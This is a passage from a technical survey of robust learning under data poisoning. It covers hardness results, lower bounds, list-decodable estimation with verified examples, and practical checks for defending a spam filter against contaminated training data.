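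*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for Gaussian inputs under strong contamination. Using the nearly-linear-time mean estimators as a component can also speed up training. For models in which most weights are zero, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi describe a robust gradient estimator from 2020 that combines filtering with a step that sets small entries to zero.

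Another way to save time is to take fewer steps. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to M/m, while accelerated methods, which carry some momentum from one step to the next, need about √(M/m), roughly a hundredfold reduction if M/m is 10,000. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) combines acceleration with Prasad and colleagues' gradient estimator for strongly convex losses under Huber contamination. Taking fewer steps also saves data if each step uses a fresh batch.

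*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) considers a model that must also cope with changes in the data distribution after training. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the training distribution. If an adversary has corrupted the training data, the method considers distributions close to the wrong one. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms that handle both corrupted training data and later changes in the distribution, with an error of order √ε.

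### What a critical point leaves open

Sever's main theorem holds for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, but its guarantee is much weaker there. It guarantees only that the clean loss is nearly flat at the returned parameters, which is true at the best model but also at a poor local minimum, a saddle point, or a plateau where the model has learned nothing.

Training without corruption can also end at a poor minimum, but an adversary can cause this deliberately. Suppose a loss has two minima, one much better than the other, and training starts on a gentle ridge between them. The clean gradient there has length 0.05, and following it leads to the better minimum. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the robust gradient may be off by about 0.1, which is enough to reverse the step and lead the run to the worse minimum. The clean gradient is zero at that minimum, so the result satisfies the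 theorem however much higher the loss is there.

The theorem's conditions are also harder to meet. The variance of the clean gradients must stay below σ² at every set of parameters that training might reach. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that Sever relies on the clean gradients having no direction of large variance, and that real data often have a few such directions. If σ is large enough to allow for them, an attacker can exploit the same allowance in every other direction. And if σ√ε exceeds the typical length of the clean gradient, an untrained network already meets the guarantee.

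## What is impossible, and what is only hard to compute

Sever's weak guarantee for neural networks could be due to a limit on every method or only to a limit on Sever. Some negative results in this field hold for every method, however much data and computing time it has. For Gaussian data, for example, no estimator of the mean can have a worst-case error much below 1.25ε. To get past such a limit, the defender needs cleaner data. Other results apply only to methods that run in a reasonable time, and they usually rest on an unproven assumption. In these cases, a stronger assumption about the clean data may help. Still other results are about a single method, such as least squares, which one example can ruin even when the median of the slopes is unharmed. Another method may then work.

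### The limit on malicious noise

Suppose a spam filter may misclassify at most a share r of clean email. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this under malicious noise unless

ε < r/(1 + r)

For r = 10%, the corrupted share must stay below about 9.1%.

For example, two rules might disagree only about emails with exactly six links, which one rule labels spam and the other labels legitimate. These make up 10% of clean emails. The learner receives 1,100 emails, and the adversary controls 100 of them. The other 1,000 include 100 correctly labelled emails with six links. If the true label is spam, the adversary submits 100 six-link emails marked legitimate. If the true label is legitimate, the adversary marks them as spam. Either way, the learner receives 100 six-link emails with each label, and the rest of the data is the same. The learner can only guess which rule is right, and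 a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of clean emails.

In general, the two cases produce the same data when (1 − ε)r = ε, which gives the stated limit. An adversary with a larger share can behave honestly part of the time. No method can overcome this limit, since neither more data nor more computing time would distinguish the two cases.

The limit is much lower for learners that use only positive examples. Kearns and Li show that if the rules are conjunctions of n yes-or-no features ("has an attachment and comes from a new address"), such a learner can succeed with high probability only if ε is below r/(n − 1). For 100 features and r = 10%, the limit is about 0.1%.

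Tossing a coin for each six-link email would misclassify only 5% of clean email, whichever rule is true. Kearns and Li remark that their results also cover classifiers that toss coins, but this example shows that the limit above does not apply to them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how much coin-tossing can help under each kind of noise. The table gives the lowest error, measured against the clean rule, that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data.

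| Noise | Ordinary classifier | Classifier that tosses coins | Both at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | ε/(1 − ε) | half of that | 5.3%, 2.6% |
| Nasty, unknown input distribution | 2ε | 1.5ε | 10%, 7.5% |
| Nasty, known input distribution | 2ε | ε | 10%, 5% |
| Agnostic | 2ε | ε | 10%, 5% |

The 2ε arises because an adversary who can relabel examples needs to relabel only half of the emails on which the two rules disagree. The rules can therefore disagree on a fraction 2ε of clean emails, and the learner will still see equal numbers of both labels among them.

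The limits for ordinary classifiers depend on a single very common input, like the six-link email. Blanc shows how to replace the coin-tossing classifier with an ordinary one of about the same error when no input is common. In the third row, a large enough set of clean, unlabelled inputs can take the place of a full description of the input distribution.

Blanc's learners for malicious and agnostic noise are efficient if they can call a subroutine that finds the rule that disagrees least often with a labelled data set. For many kinds of rule, no fast subroutine is known. In an early sign of this difficulty, Kearns and Li showed that learning conjunctions in polynomial time with ε close to its limit, and with a conjunction as the output, is at least as hard as improving the best known approximation for set cover. Set cover is the problem of covering a set of items with as few of the available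 subsets as possible.

### Linear classifiers with a few wrong labels

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. If some linear classifier fits every example, linear programming finds one quickly. If every linear classifier misclassifies at least a few examples, finding the best one is NP-hard, a result that *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits to Johnson and Preparata in 1978. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems, including many that researchers have tried for decades to solve quickly.

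In 2006, Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, and independently Guruswami and Raghavendra, showed that it is also NP-hard to find a classifier that is merely good. Even if some linear classifier is right on 99% of the examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one that is right on 51%, unless P = NP. The same holds for any other constant below 100% in place of 99%. Getting 50% is trivial, because either w or −w is right on at least half of the examples that do not lie exactly on the boundary.

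These proofs assume the learner must output a linear classifier, but a real defender would accept any classifier that predicts well. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* extends the result to classifiers that take the sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that finding a good linear classifier is hard even when a single conjunction of features explains nearly all the data.

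*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) removes the restriction on the output, but needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The assumption is about systems of equations in n unknowns that are each 1 or −1, where each equation gives the product of some K of the unknowns. If the equations are random, any assignment satisfies about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell a random system from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. Gaussian elimination finds an assignment that satisfies all the equations if one exists, but it fails if even a small share of them are wrong.

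The reduction turns a random system into a data set whose labels are assigned by coin toss, and a nearly satisfiable system into one that a linear classifier fits almost perfectly. An efficient learner that beat chance on the second kind of data set could distinguish the two kinds of system, because it could not beat chance on a large enough data set with coin-toss labels. Under the assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of even ½ − 1/nᶜ, for any constant c, although some linear classifier has an error as small as we like. This holds even when every input is a vector of 1s and −1s.

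The evidence for this assumption is fairly good, since several large families of algorithms provably fail on such systems. But it is still a conjecture, and researchers refuted a broader conjecture from an earlier paper by Daniely within about a year. Learning a linear classifier from such data is therefore probably hard to compute, but it is possible, because trying every linear classifier would reach an error of order ε.

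With arbitrary inputs, efficient learners can still tolerate a very small corrupted share. As Blanc and colleagues recall, Kearns and Li showed how to convert any efficient learner that needs m clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. The idea is to train on many small samples and keep the classifier that disagrees least with a larger one. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.69%, a sample is entirely clean with probability

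(1 − 0.0069)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

so a few thousand attempts will probably include a clean one. Blanc and colleagues extend this conversion to nasty noise. The tolerable share shrinks as models get larger, because larger models need more examples.

### A convex loss can choose the wrong classifier

In practice, training minimizes a convex surrogate for the number of errors, such as the hinge or logistic loss, which is much easier to optimize. This can fail badly even when a good classifier is easy to find.

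Suppose 98 clean examples have inputs x = 0.01 or x = −0.01, and each label is the sign of x. Any positive weight w classifies all of them correctly. The adversary adds two examples with x = 1 and label −1. A positive weight is still right on 98 of the 100 examples. Write φ(t) for the loss when y w·x = t. The average loss is then

L(w) = 0.98 φ(0.01w) + 0.02 φ(−w)

and its slope at w = 0 is

L′(0) = (0.0098 − 0.02) φ′(0) = −0.0102 φ′(0)

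The hinge, logistic and squared losses all decrease at t = 0, so φ′(0) is negative and L′(0) is positive. Because L is convex, its minimum is at a negative weight, which misclassifies all 98 clean examples. The same happens for any convex loss that decreases at 0 if the clean inputs have size γ and ε exceeds γ/(1 + γ). When the clean examples lie close to the boundary, a very small fraction of poisoned examples is enough to cause this failure, and their inputs can lie within the natural range.

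The surrogate loss causes this failure. With one feature, we could avoid it by counting the errors for w = 1 and w = −1. Sever would also work here, since at the minimum of the surrogate loss each poisoned gradient is 49 times as long as a clean one. With many features, there are too many directions to count the errors for each, and by the hardness results no faster method works on every data set.

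### Why the Tukey median is hard to compute

The Tukey median is hard to compute for much the same reason. A linear classifier w classifies an example (x, y) correctly when w·(yx) is positive. The share of examples it gets wrong is therefore the share of the points yx on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The smallest such share over all w is the Tukey depth of the origin among these points. Computing the error of the best linear classifier is NP-hard, and an algorithm that computed the depth of a given point would also compute that error.

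This argument covers the depth of a single point, but computing the median requires finding the deepest one. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, cite a 2006 report by Bernholt for the NP-hardness of the median itself. They note that this result applies to worst-case data, so it does not show that robust mean estimation is hard. A sample that is 95% Gaussian is far from the worst case, and the filter then comes within order ε√log(1/ε) of the mean in polynomial time.

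### Can an efficient method reach order ε?

For exactly Gaussian data, the Tukey median's error is of order ε, which is smaller than the filter's guarantee by a factor of √log(1/ε). The best evidence that efficient methods cannot remove this factor under strong contamination comes from results on statistical query algorithms.

A statistical query algorithm accesses data only through approximate averages. For each query, it chooses a bounded function q and a tolerance λ, and receives some number within λ of the average of q over the data distribution. The algorithm is efficient if both the number of queries and 1/λ grow at most polynomially with the dimension. The tolerance plays the role of sampling error, since an average over n real examples has an error of about 1/√n. Most known learning algorithms can be written in this form, including gradient descent, which needs only average gradients,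 and the best-known exception is Gaussian elimination.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reports a lower bound by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. If the adversary can both add and remove points, any statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries to achieve error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε). The bound does not rely on any unproven assumption, but it applies only to statistical query algorithms.

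A small calculation shows why removing points helps the adversary. Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in some direction, and the adversary wants to shift the mean without changing the variance. If the adversary only adds points, and puts a share ε of the data at distance a from the clean mean, the variance is

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)a²

The variance equals 1 when a = 1/√(1 − ε), which shifts the mean by ε/√(1 − ε), or 0.051 at ε = 5%. An adversary who can also remove points can shift the mean further by replacing the 5% of clean points farthest from the centre along that direction. The remaining clean points have variance 0.76, so the adversary can place the poison at a distance of about 2.4 and shift the mean by 0.12 while keeping the variance at exactly 1.

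The lower bound uses a more elaborate version of this trick. The corrupted data match many moments of a standard Gaussian along one hidden direction and are exactly Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. In high dimensions, there are exponentially many candidates for the hidden direction that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and a typical query gives almost the same answer for all of them.

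If the adversary can see the sample but only add points, Diakonikolas and colleagues reach error of order ε in polynomial time. (Their paper calls this "strong contamination", a name that usually also allows removal.) The filter doesn't reach this error because it checks one direction at a time. Clean points are sometimes √log(1/ε) away from the mean in any one direction, so the filter cannot safely remove poison at that distance. But a clean point is very unlikely to be that far out in many perpendicular directions at once. The new algorithm therefore checks a number of directions proportional to log(1/ε) together and removes points that are too far out across the whole group.

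This controls the error in all but about log(1/ε) dimensions. The algorithm can search those remaining dimensions in exponential time, since 2^(β log₂(1/ε)) is only (1/ε)^β. For a known identity covariance and small ε, the error can come close to 1.77ε, while no algorithm can do better than 1.25ε. With an unknown covariance, the error is still of order ε, but the running time grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

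### Hidden groups in graphs

Statistical query lower bounds apply to the number of queries, not to the time needed to process the answers, so they cannot provide evidence of hardness for every estimation problem. Suppose we know only that the clean data's p-th moments are bounded, meaning that the average of |v·(X − μ)|ᵖ is at most 1 in every direction v. The best possible error is then of order ε^(1 − 1/p). For p = 4 this is ε^(3/4), which the filter reaches if the covariance is known to be the identity. Hopkins and Li point out that a statistical query algorithm can reach the best possible error with polynomially many queries, but the only known ways to process the answers take exponential time.

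As of 2019, no efficient algorithm was known to achieve error below √ε using only a bound on the moments. Hopkins and Li relate this gap to a problem about graphs. In a graph where every node has the same number of edges, the expansion of a set of nodes is the probability that a single random step from a random node in the set leaves the set. In a social network, a group whose members are friends mostly with one another has expansion near 0, while a set of people scattered across the network has expansion near 1. Raghavendra and Steurer's small-set expansion hypothesis states that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph that has a small set with expansion near 0 from one in which every set of that size has expansion near 1.

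Hopkins and Li turn a graph into a cloud of points, one for each node, using the eigenvectors of the random walk with eigenvalue at least ½. If a set contains a share s of the nodes and has expansion Φ, the average of its points has squared length at least

(½ − Φ)/s

For a completely closed group of 1% of the nodes, this average is at least 7 from the origin. The group therefore shifts the mean by about 0.07, which is of order √ε for ε = 1%. If every small set expands well, no small group of points can shift the mean nearly as much.

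So an algorithm that could certify that no small part of a data set shifts its mean by order √ε would also solve the graph problem. The same is true of an algorithm that could certify bounded moments, even if it only had to distinguish a data set whose first hundred moments look sub-Gaussian from one whose fourth moment is very large.

Existing algorithms rely on such certificates, so these results are evidence that current approaches cannot be improved much. Whether some estimator could succeed without a certificate remains open. Hopkins and Li rule that out only under a stronger, nonstandard hypothesis, in which the closed group is the only one of its size. Even then, their result applies to data that satisfy a weaker assumption than bounded moments, namely that removing one particular share of the clean data barely changes the mean.

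### Assumptions that make the problem easier

Most of these hardness results are about algorithms that must work even when the data encodes a hard computational problem, and the rest apply only to a restricted class of algorithms. Many natural distributions have additional structure that an algorithm can use.

For mean estimation, the useful structure is a short proof that the moments are bounded. A bound C on the fourth moment in every direction means that the polynomial

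C‖v‖⁴ − E[(v·(X − μ))⁴]

is never negative. Checking this is hard in general, but it is obvious if the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. A convex program can search for such a sum efficiently. For example, if the coordinates of X are independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1, then E[(v·X)⁴] = 3‖v‖⁴ − 2Σvᵢ⁴. With C = 3, the polynomial is therefore 2Σ(vᵢ²)², which is a sum of squares.

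Suppose we find any (1 − ε)n points whose p-th moments are bounded. This set shares at least (1 − 2ε)n points with the clean ones. Because both sets have bounded moments, dropping the points outside the overlap moves either mean by at most order ε^(1 − 1/p), so the two means differ by at most that order. Searching over all subsets would take exponential time. The sum-of-squares method replaces the search with a convex problem, which works when the clean data's moment bound has a sum-of-squares proof.

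Hopkins and Li, and independently Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer, used this method in 2018 to achieve error of order ε^(1 − 1/p) in polynomial time for any fixed p. It works for distributions with independent coordinates and bounded moments, among others. In 2024, Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel proved that the required proofs exist for every sub-Gaussian distribution. Efficient algorithms can therefore come close to the best possible rate for sub-Gaussian data even when the covariance is unknown. This is compatible with the evidence from graphs, where only a fixed number of moments are well behaved. However, the exponent in the running time grows with p.

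Linear classifiers also become easier to learn if the inputs are well behaved. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) describes earlier polynomial-time algorithms for Gaussian inputs where an adversary has changed some of the labels. Their error is at most a constant times that of the best linear classifier, plus an arbitrarily small amount. With arbitrary inputs, even beating 50% accuracy is computationally hard.

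Matching the error of the best linear classifier, up to a small excess, takes longer. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) describes the main technique, which fits a polynomial to the labels by minimizing the sum of absolute errors and then predicts with its sign. Under suitable input distributions, the degree depends only on the desired excess, so the running time is polynomial in the number of features for any fixed excess. But a polynomial of degree 10 in 100 features already has about 47 trillion coefficients. There is evidence that the steep growth in running time as the excess shrinks is unavoidable, even for Gaussian inputs.

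These guarantees no longer apply if the inputs are not Gaussian. Testable learning addresses this by letting the algorithm examine the data and refuse to return a classifier. The algorithm must return a classifier when the inputs are Gaussian, and whenever it returns one, its error bound must hold for any input distribution. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for testable learning whose error is again proportional to that of the best linear classifier.

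## When half or more of the data is corrupted

Every guarantee so far against an adversary who sees the data has required that less than half of the data be corrupted. When most of the data may be bad, it is easier to work with the trusted share, α = 1 − ε, the fraction of examples that are clean. Once α is one half or less, no method can reliably return a single good answer. But Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a method can often narrow the possibilities to a few candidates, and a handful of verified examples can then identify the right one.

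### Why one answer is impossible

Suppose half the data are clean draws from N(0, 1), and the adversary fills the other half with draws from N(100, 1). The data would look the same if the clean distribution were N(100, 1) and the adversary had supplied the draws from N(0, 1). Any estimate of the clean mean is at least 50 away from one of the two possible values, and the adversary can make this error as large as it likes by replacing 100 with a larger number. Knowing that the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 does not help, and neither does having unlimited data.

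When only a third of the data is clean (α = 1/3), the adversary can add two shifted copies of the clean data. The data then form three equal groups, any of which could be the clean one. Suppose the groups lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 100. A method that returns one answer can be close to at most one corner, so if each group is equally likely to be clean, the method is right at most a third of the time. An estimate at the centre of the triangle would be about 58 away from every corner. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that, in general, the adversary can arrange 1/α well-separated groups.

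A list of the three group means, however, always contains a good answer.

### Why a short list is enough

In list-decodable learning, a method returns a short list of candidates and succeeds if at least one of them is accurate. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces the idea to coding theory. In the 1950s, Elias and Wozencraft proposed that when there is too much noise, a decoder should return every message that could have produced the one it received. Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied the idea to clustering in 2008.

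Three separate groups are an easy case. An adversary might instead spread the corrupted points so that many overlapping subsets look genuine. Charikar and colleagues give a short argument that this cannot force a long list of candidate answers.

We call a set of at least αn examples stable if every subset of at least ½α²n examples has a mean within distance a of the whole set's mean. This is stronger than the stability the filter needs, because the subsets can be much smaller. We assume that the clean examples form a stable set. We then collect stable sets from the data, adding a new one only if it shares at most ½α²n examples with each set already collected, and stop when no more qualify.

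For α = 1/3, suppose we could collect six sets. They would contain at least 2n examples, counting repeats. Each of the 15 pairs shares at most n/18 examples, so the sets would include at least

2n − 15n/18 ≈ 1.17n

different examples, which is more than there are. The same count shows that the collection never exceeds 2/α sets.

The clean set is either in the collection or shares more than ½α²n examples with some set J in the collection. In the second case, the mean of the shared examples is within distance a of both the clean mean and the mean of J, so those two means are within 2a of each other. In either case, the list of means contains one within 2a of the clean mean.

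The shared examples may make up only a fraction α/2 of the clean ones, which determines how large a must be. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the mean of a subset that small can be off by about σ√(2/α). For a standard Gaussian, it can be off by about √(2 log(2/α)). In both cases, the error grows as α falls, and more data does not remove it.

### The theorem for convex losses

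Searching for stable sets takes exponential time. Charikar and colleagues' main result is a polynomial-time method for any convex loss. Suppose that αn of the examples are independent clean draws and that an adversary who has seen them supplies the rest. Let θ range over a convex region of radius R, and let F be the expected loss on clean data, with its minimum at θ*. The theorem assumes that at every θ in the region, the clean gradients vary around ∇F(θ) with variance at most σ² in every direction. The method then returns an ellipsoid that contains some θ with

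F(θ) − F(θ*) ≤ 18σR/√α

The squared semi-axes of the ellipsoid add up to at most 6R²/α, compared with dR² for a ball of radius R in d dimensions. With d = 10,000 parameters and α = 0.1, the sum is at most 60R² for the ellipsoid and 10,000R² for the ball, so the method has ruled out most of the region without anyone verifying an example.

The loss bound is not always useful. In logistic regression, a model with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69, so a bound above that is uninformative. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is essentially vacuous in a typical logistic regression case.

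To get from an ellipsoid to a list, the theorem needs the loss of each example to curve upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction. Then for any s between 0 and ½, there is a list of at most 1/((1 − s)α) candidates, and at least one lies within order

(σ/m) · √(log(2/α)/(αs))

of θ*. With α = 1/3 and s = 0.1, the list has at most three entries, which is as short as the triangle allows. The radius R no longer matters.

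Mean estimation meets the curvature condition because ½‖θ − x‖² curves equally in all directions. Linear regression does not, because the squared loss of one example curves only along its input x and is flat in every perpendicular direction.

### How the algorithm works

Plain training fits one θ to all the examples, so poisoned examples directly affect the estimate. This algorithm instead gives each example its own parameters.

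1. Start every example with weight 1.
2. Choose parameters θᵢ for each example i to minimize the weighted sum of the losses, plus a penalty on the size of the smallest ellipsoid (centred at the origin) that contains all the θᵢ.
3. If the squared semi-axes of that ellipsoid add up to at most 6R²/α, stop.
4. Otherwise, for each example, look at averages of at least αn/2 of the fitted θᵢ and find the one that gives this example the lowest loss. Record how much higher that loss is than the example's loss at its own θᵢ.
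5. Reduce each example's weight in proportion to this excess, so that the example with the largest excess drops to zero. Go back to step 2.

Poisoned examples can now affect the clean ones only by stretching the ellipsoid. A clean example has many others like it, so some average of their parameters fits it nearly as well as its own. A few poisoned examples that stretch the ellipsoid on their own don't have enough similar examples for this, so they lose weight quickly. Charikar and colleagues prove that clean examples lose weight at most half as fast, on average, as the whole data set, so they keep at least half their total weight. A poisoned group as large as the clean one also survives, because nothing distinguishes the two.

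When the curvature condition holds, the method groups the θᵢ into clusters and runs again on each one, halving the radius each time. The centres of the final clusters are the candidates.

### Choosing from the list with verified examples

Someone still has to pick a candidate. In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives a small number k of examples known to be clean, perhaps because a person has checked them.

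Suppose the list holds the three group means from the triangle, now at distance D from each other, and the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Average the k verified examples and choose the nearest candidate. A wrong candidate can be nearer than the right one only if the random error of the average, measured along the line between them, exceeds D/2. That error has standard deviation 1/√k, and there are two wrong candidates, so the probability of a mistake is at most

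2Φ(−√k · D/2)

To keep this below 1%, k must be at least about 26.5/D².

| Candidates | Distance between them | Verified examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 |
| 100 | 2 | 14 |

The number of verified examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 3 candidates to 100 only doubles it. It does not depend on the number of dimensions. By contrast, to estimate a mean in 1,000 dimensions to within 1 from verified examples alone, we would need about 1,000 of them.

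In practice, no candidate exactly equals the true mean. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, describe a test that works when at least one candidate is within distance *a* of it. The test compares every pair of candidates at least 4*a* apart, and the candidate closer to the average of the verified examples wins. It then returns any candidate that wins all its comparisons. With enough verified examples, the candidate within *a* of the true mean wins all its comparisons, so any other candidate that does the same must be less than 4*a* from it, and therefore within 5*a* of the true mean. For a list of length *L*, the test needs on the order of (log *L*)/*a*² verified examples.

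The reduction also works in reverse. If a method can learn from k verified examples alone, we can run it on many random sets of k untrusted examples and list the results. At α = 1/3 and k = 7, about one set in 2,187 is entirely clean.

### Better lists for means

For clean data of bounded variance, the 2017 theorem gives an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α) from about d/α examples. In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart then showed that the error for Gaussian data can be reduced to order √log(1/α), and that no list of length polynomial in 1/α can improve on this. The table below omits constants and sets σ to 1.

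| Trusted share α | Groups the adversary can imitate | Error, bounded variance | Error, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 23 | 2.1 |

These errors are large compared with those when only a minority of the data is corrupted, but a typical clean point in 1,000 dimensions is itself about 32 from the mean.

Their algorithm, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a multi-filter, generalises the filter. When the data vary too much in some direction, it may be unclear which points to delete. The algorithm can then split the data into two overlapping sets, at least one of which keeps nearly all the clean points, and continue with both.

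Chen, Compton and colleagues asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate answer. Earlier proofs could not show this, because they could not distinguish the clean distribution from a small, lopsided part of it. The 2025 result is that for Gaussian data with identity covariance, an error of a is possible with a list of length

exp(O(log²(1/α)/a²))

and that this length is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. The length does not depend on the dimension. It still grows very fast as a shrinks. With the constant set to 1 and α = 0.25, an error of 0.5 takes about 2,200 candidates and an error of 0.1 takes more than 10⁸³. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when α and a are fixed, but the number of examples it needs is exponential in the length of the list, so for now the result is about what is possible in principle.

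### Regression is much harder to compute

In 2019, two groups used the sum-of-squares method to find the first algorithms for list-decodable linear regression that run in polynomial time for any fixed α. One group was Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, and the other was Raghavendra and Yau, in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*. The algorithm by Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari needs (d/α) to a power of order 1/α⁴ examples. With d = 10 features, α = 1/3 and the constant in the exponent set to 1, that is about 10¹²⁰ examples.

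*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that requirements of this kind are unavoidable. With unlimited computing time, about d/α³ examples are enough to produce a list of order 1/α candidates, one of them within order (σ/α)√log(1/α) of the true weights, where σ is now the standard deviation of the label noise. But a statistical query algorithm that finds even a moderately accurate candidate needs an enormous list, an enormous number of queries, or queries so precise that simulating them requires a number of examples equal to d raised to a power of order 1/√α (for noise that is not too small). In the proof, the adversary again hides a direction by matching moments, and corrupting a majority of the data lets it match many more of them. As before, the bound covers only statistical query algorithms.

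The problem is hard because the corrupted examples can be arbitrary. If they instead follow other straight lines, so that the data forms k well-separated groups of equal size, a known algorithm takes time only slightly more than polynomial in k. Running times get worse when the inputs are not Gaussian. The method in *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) handles a wider class of inputs, but the exponent in its running time is itself an exponential tower in 1/α.

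*List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching*, a preprint by Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani (2025), claims a fast algorithm with a list of order 1/α and an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. This appears to contradict the 2021 paper, which proves that in high dimensions any list of polynomial length has an error of at least order (σ/α)/√log(1/α), however much data there is. The method also relies on random buckets that contain few corrupted examples, which is hard to reconcile with a corrupted majority. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

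A more promising approach uses the source of each example. Suppose the data arrive in batches of b examples, one batch per source, and a share α of the batches are entirely clean. Averaging the gradients within a batch reduces their variance by a factor of b. If the current weights are at distance r from the true ones, a robust gradient then has an error of order r/√(αb), so each step makes progress only if b is well above 1/α. Das, Jain, Kong and Sen (2023) used this idea to get a polynomial-time algorithm. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reduced the required batch size to order (1/α)^c for any fixed c > 0, under stronger assumptions on the inputs. A smaller c means a longer running time. At α = 1%, with c = ½ and the constants set to 1, the requirement falls from 100 examples per source to 10.

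### Where a trusted minority is realistic

Crowdsourced reports fit the model well because most contributors may be careless or paid to lie, each person's reports form a natural batch, and an organisation can usually check a few answers itself. Meister and Valiant, in *A Data Prism* (2017), study workers who each answer some of n yes-or-no questions. Only a share α of the workers are reliable, and the others may collude. The number of verified answers their method needs depends on α and the desired accuracy but not on n.

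Returning a list also works well for mixed populations, where we want the whole list and so need no verified data to choose among the candidates. If customers fall into several groups with different habits, we can treat any one group as the clean data and the rest as corruption. The guarantee then applies to every group, so the list contains a candidate close to each group's mean. Charikar and colleagues show that their method also sorts most of the points into the correct groups if the group means are at least about σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors, even with some arbitrary points mixed in.

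The list is of little use to someone who needs one model and can verify nothing. Suppose a company scrapes product reviews, suspects that two thirds of them are fake, and cannot confirm any purchases. It may end up with three candidate models and no better way to choose than at random. Averaging the candidates leads back to the centre of the triangle, and scraping more reviews produces the same three candidates. The company can still rely on predictions where all three models agree, as long as the good candidate is accurate there. For the rest, it needs genuine reviews from a source the adversary cannot reach, such as a random sample of its own confirmed customers.

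## Checking whether a defence works

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails that its users report, applies one of the defences described so far, and gets a good score on held-out emails. This doesn't yet show that poison could do little harm. The defence has conditions that the data may not meet, and the held-out emails came from the same users. Before relying on the model, the company can run six checks in this order:

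1. Name the contamination model: what could an adversary add, change or delete?
2. Justify the assumed corrupted share ε.
3. Test the defence's assumptions on data known to be clean.
4. Compute the largest eigenvalue that remains after filtering.
5. Refit the model over a range of values of ε.
6. Attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works.

The first two checks determine what the later ones have to measure. The third takes little effort and can rule out a defence before anyone spends weeks attacking it.

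### The adversary's access and share

The right contamination model depends on who can change the data and how. If outsiders can only send in reports, they can add emails but not remove any, so Huber contamination is a reasonable model. If a contractor can edit the finished file, the only safe choice is to assume strong contamination.

The company can estimate ε by counting how many reports an attacker could control. If it holds 20,000 reports and accepts at most 20 from each account, someone who opens 50 accounts can supply 1,000 of them, or 5%. An audit gives a second estimate. If the company traces 500 randomly chosen reports to their senders and finds no fakes, ε is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditors have to confirm where each report came from, because a poisoned email can look ordinary.

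### Tests on data known to be clean

The simplest test is to run the whole defence on verified examples. It should remove almost none of them. If it removes many, either the clean data break its assumptions or there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. Anderson and Phillips stress that the filter's usual limit on the eigenvalue assumes identity covariance and far more examples than dimensions.

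A small verified set can fail this test even if the training set is large enough. For standard Gaussian data with d = 5,000 features, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.7 for n = 50,000 training examples but 17 for n = 500 verified ones. The company can avoid this problem by measuring the variance of the verified examples only along v, the direction that the filter finds in the training data. For roughly Gaussian data, 200 examples are enough to estimate this variance to within about 10%, whatever the dimension. If the verified examples vary as much along v as the training data do, the large eigenvalue is natural and the filter is about to delete clean data.

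An honest minority can cause such an eigenvalue. Suppose 10% of users write in French, and their emails lie 6 standard deviations from the English ones along v. The variance along v is then

1 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 6² = 4.24

while the filter's limit at ε = 10% is 1.69. The filter deletes the French emails, just as it would delete poison in the same place. It cannot tell the two apart, because the data would be the same in either case.

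A defence that deletes most of a small group's emails may hardly change the overall test score. If French speakers send 2% of the test emails and the model gets every one wrong, the overall error rises by at most two percentage points. The company should record every deletion, compare deletion rates by language, region and source, and measure each group's error on verified data. If 10% of the training emails are French and the rest are English, an overall deletion rate of 5% could mean that the defence deleted 1% of the English emails and 41% of the French ones.

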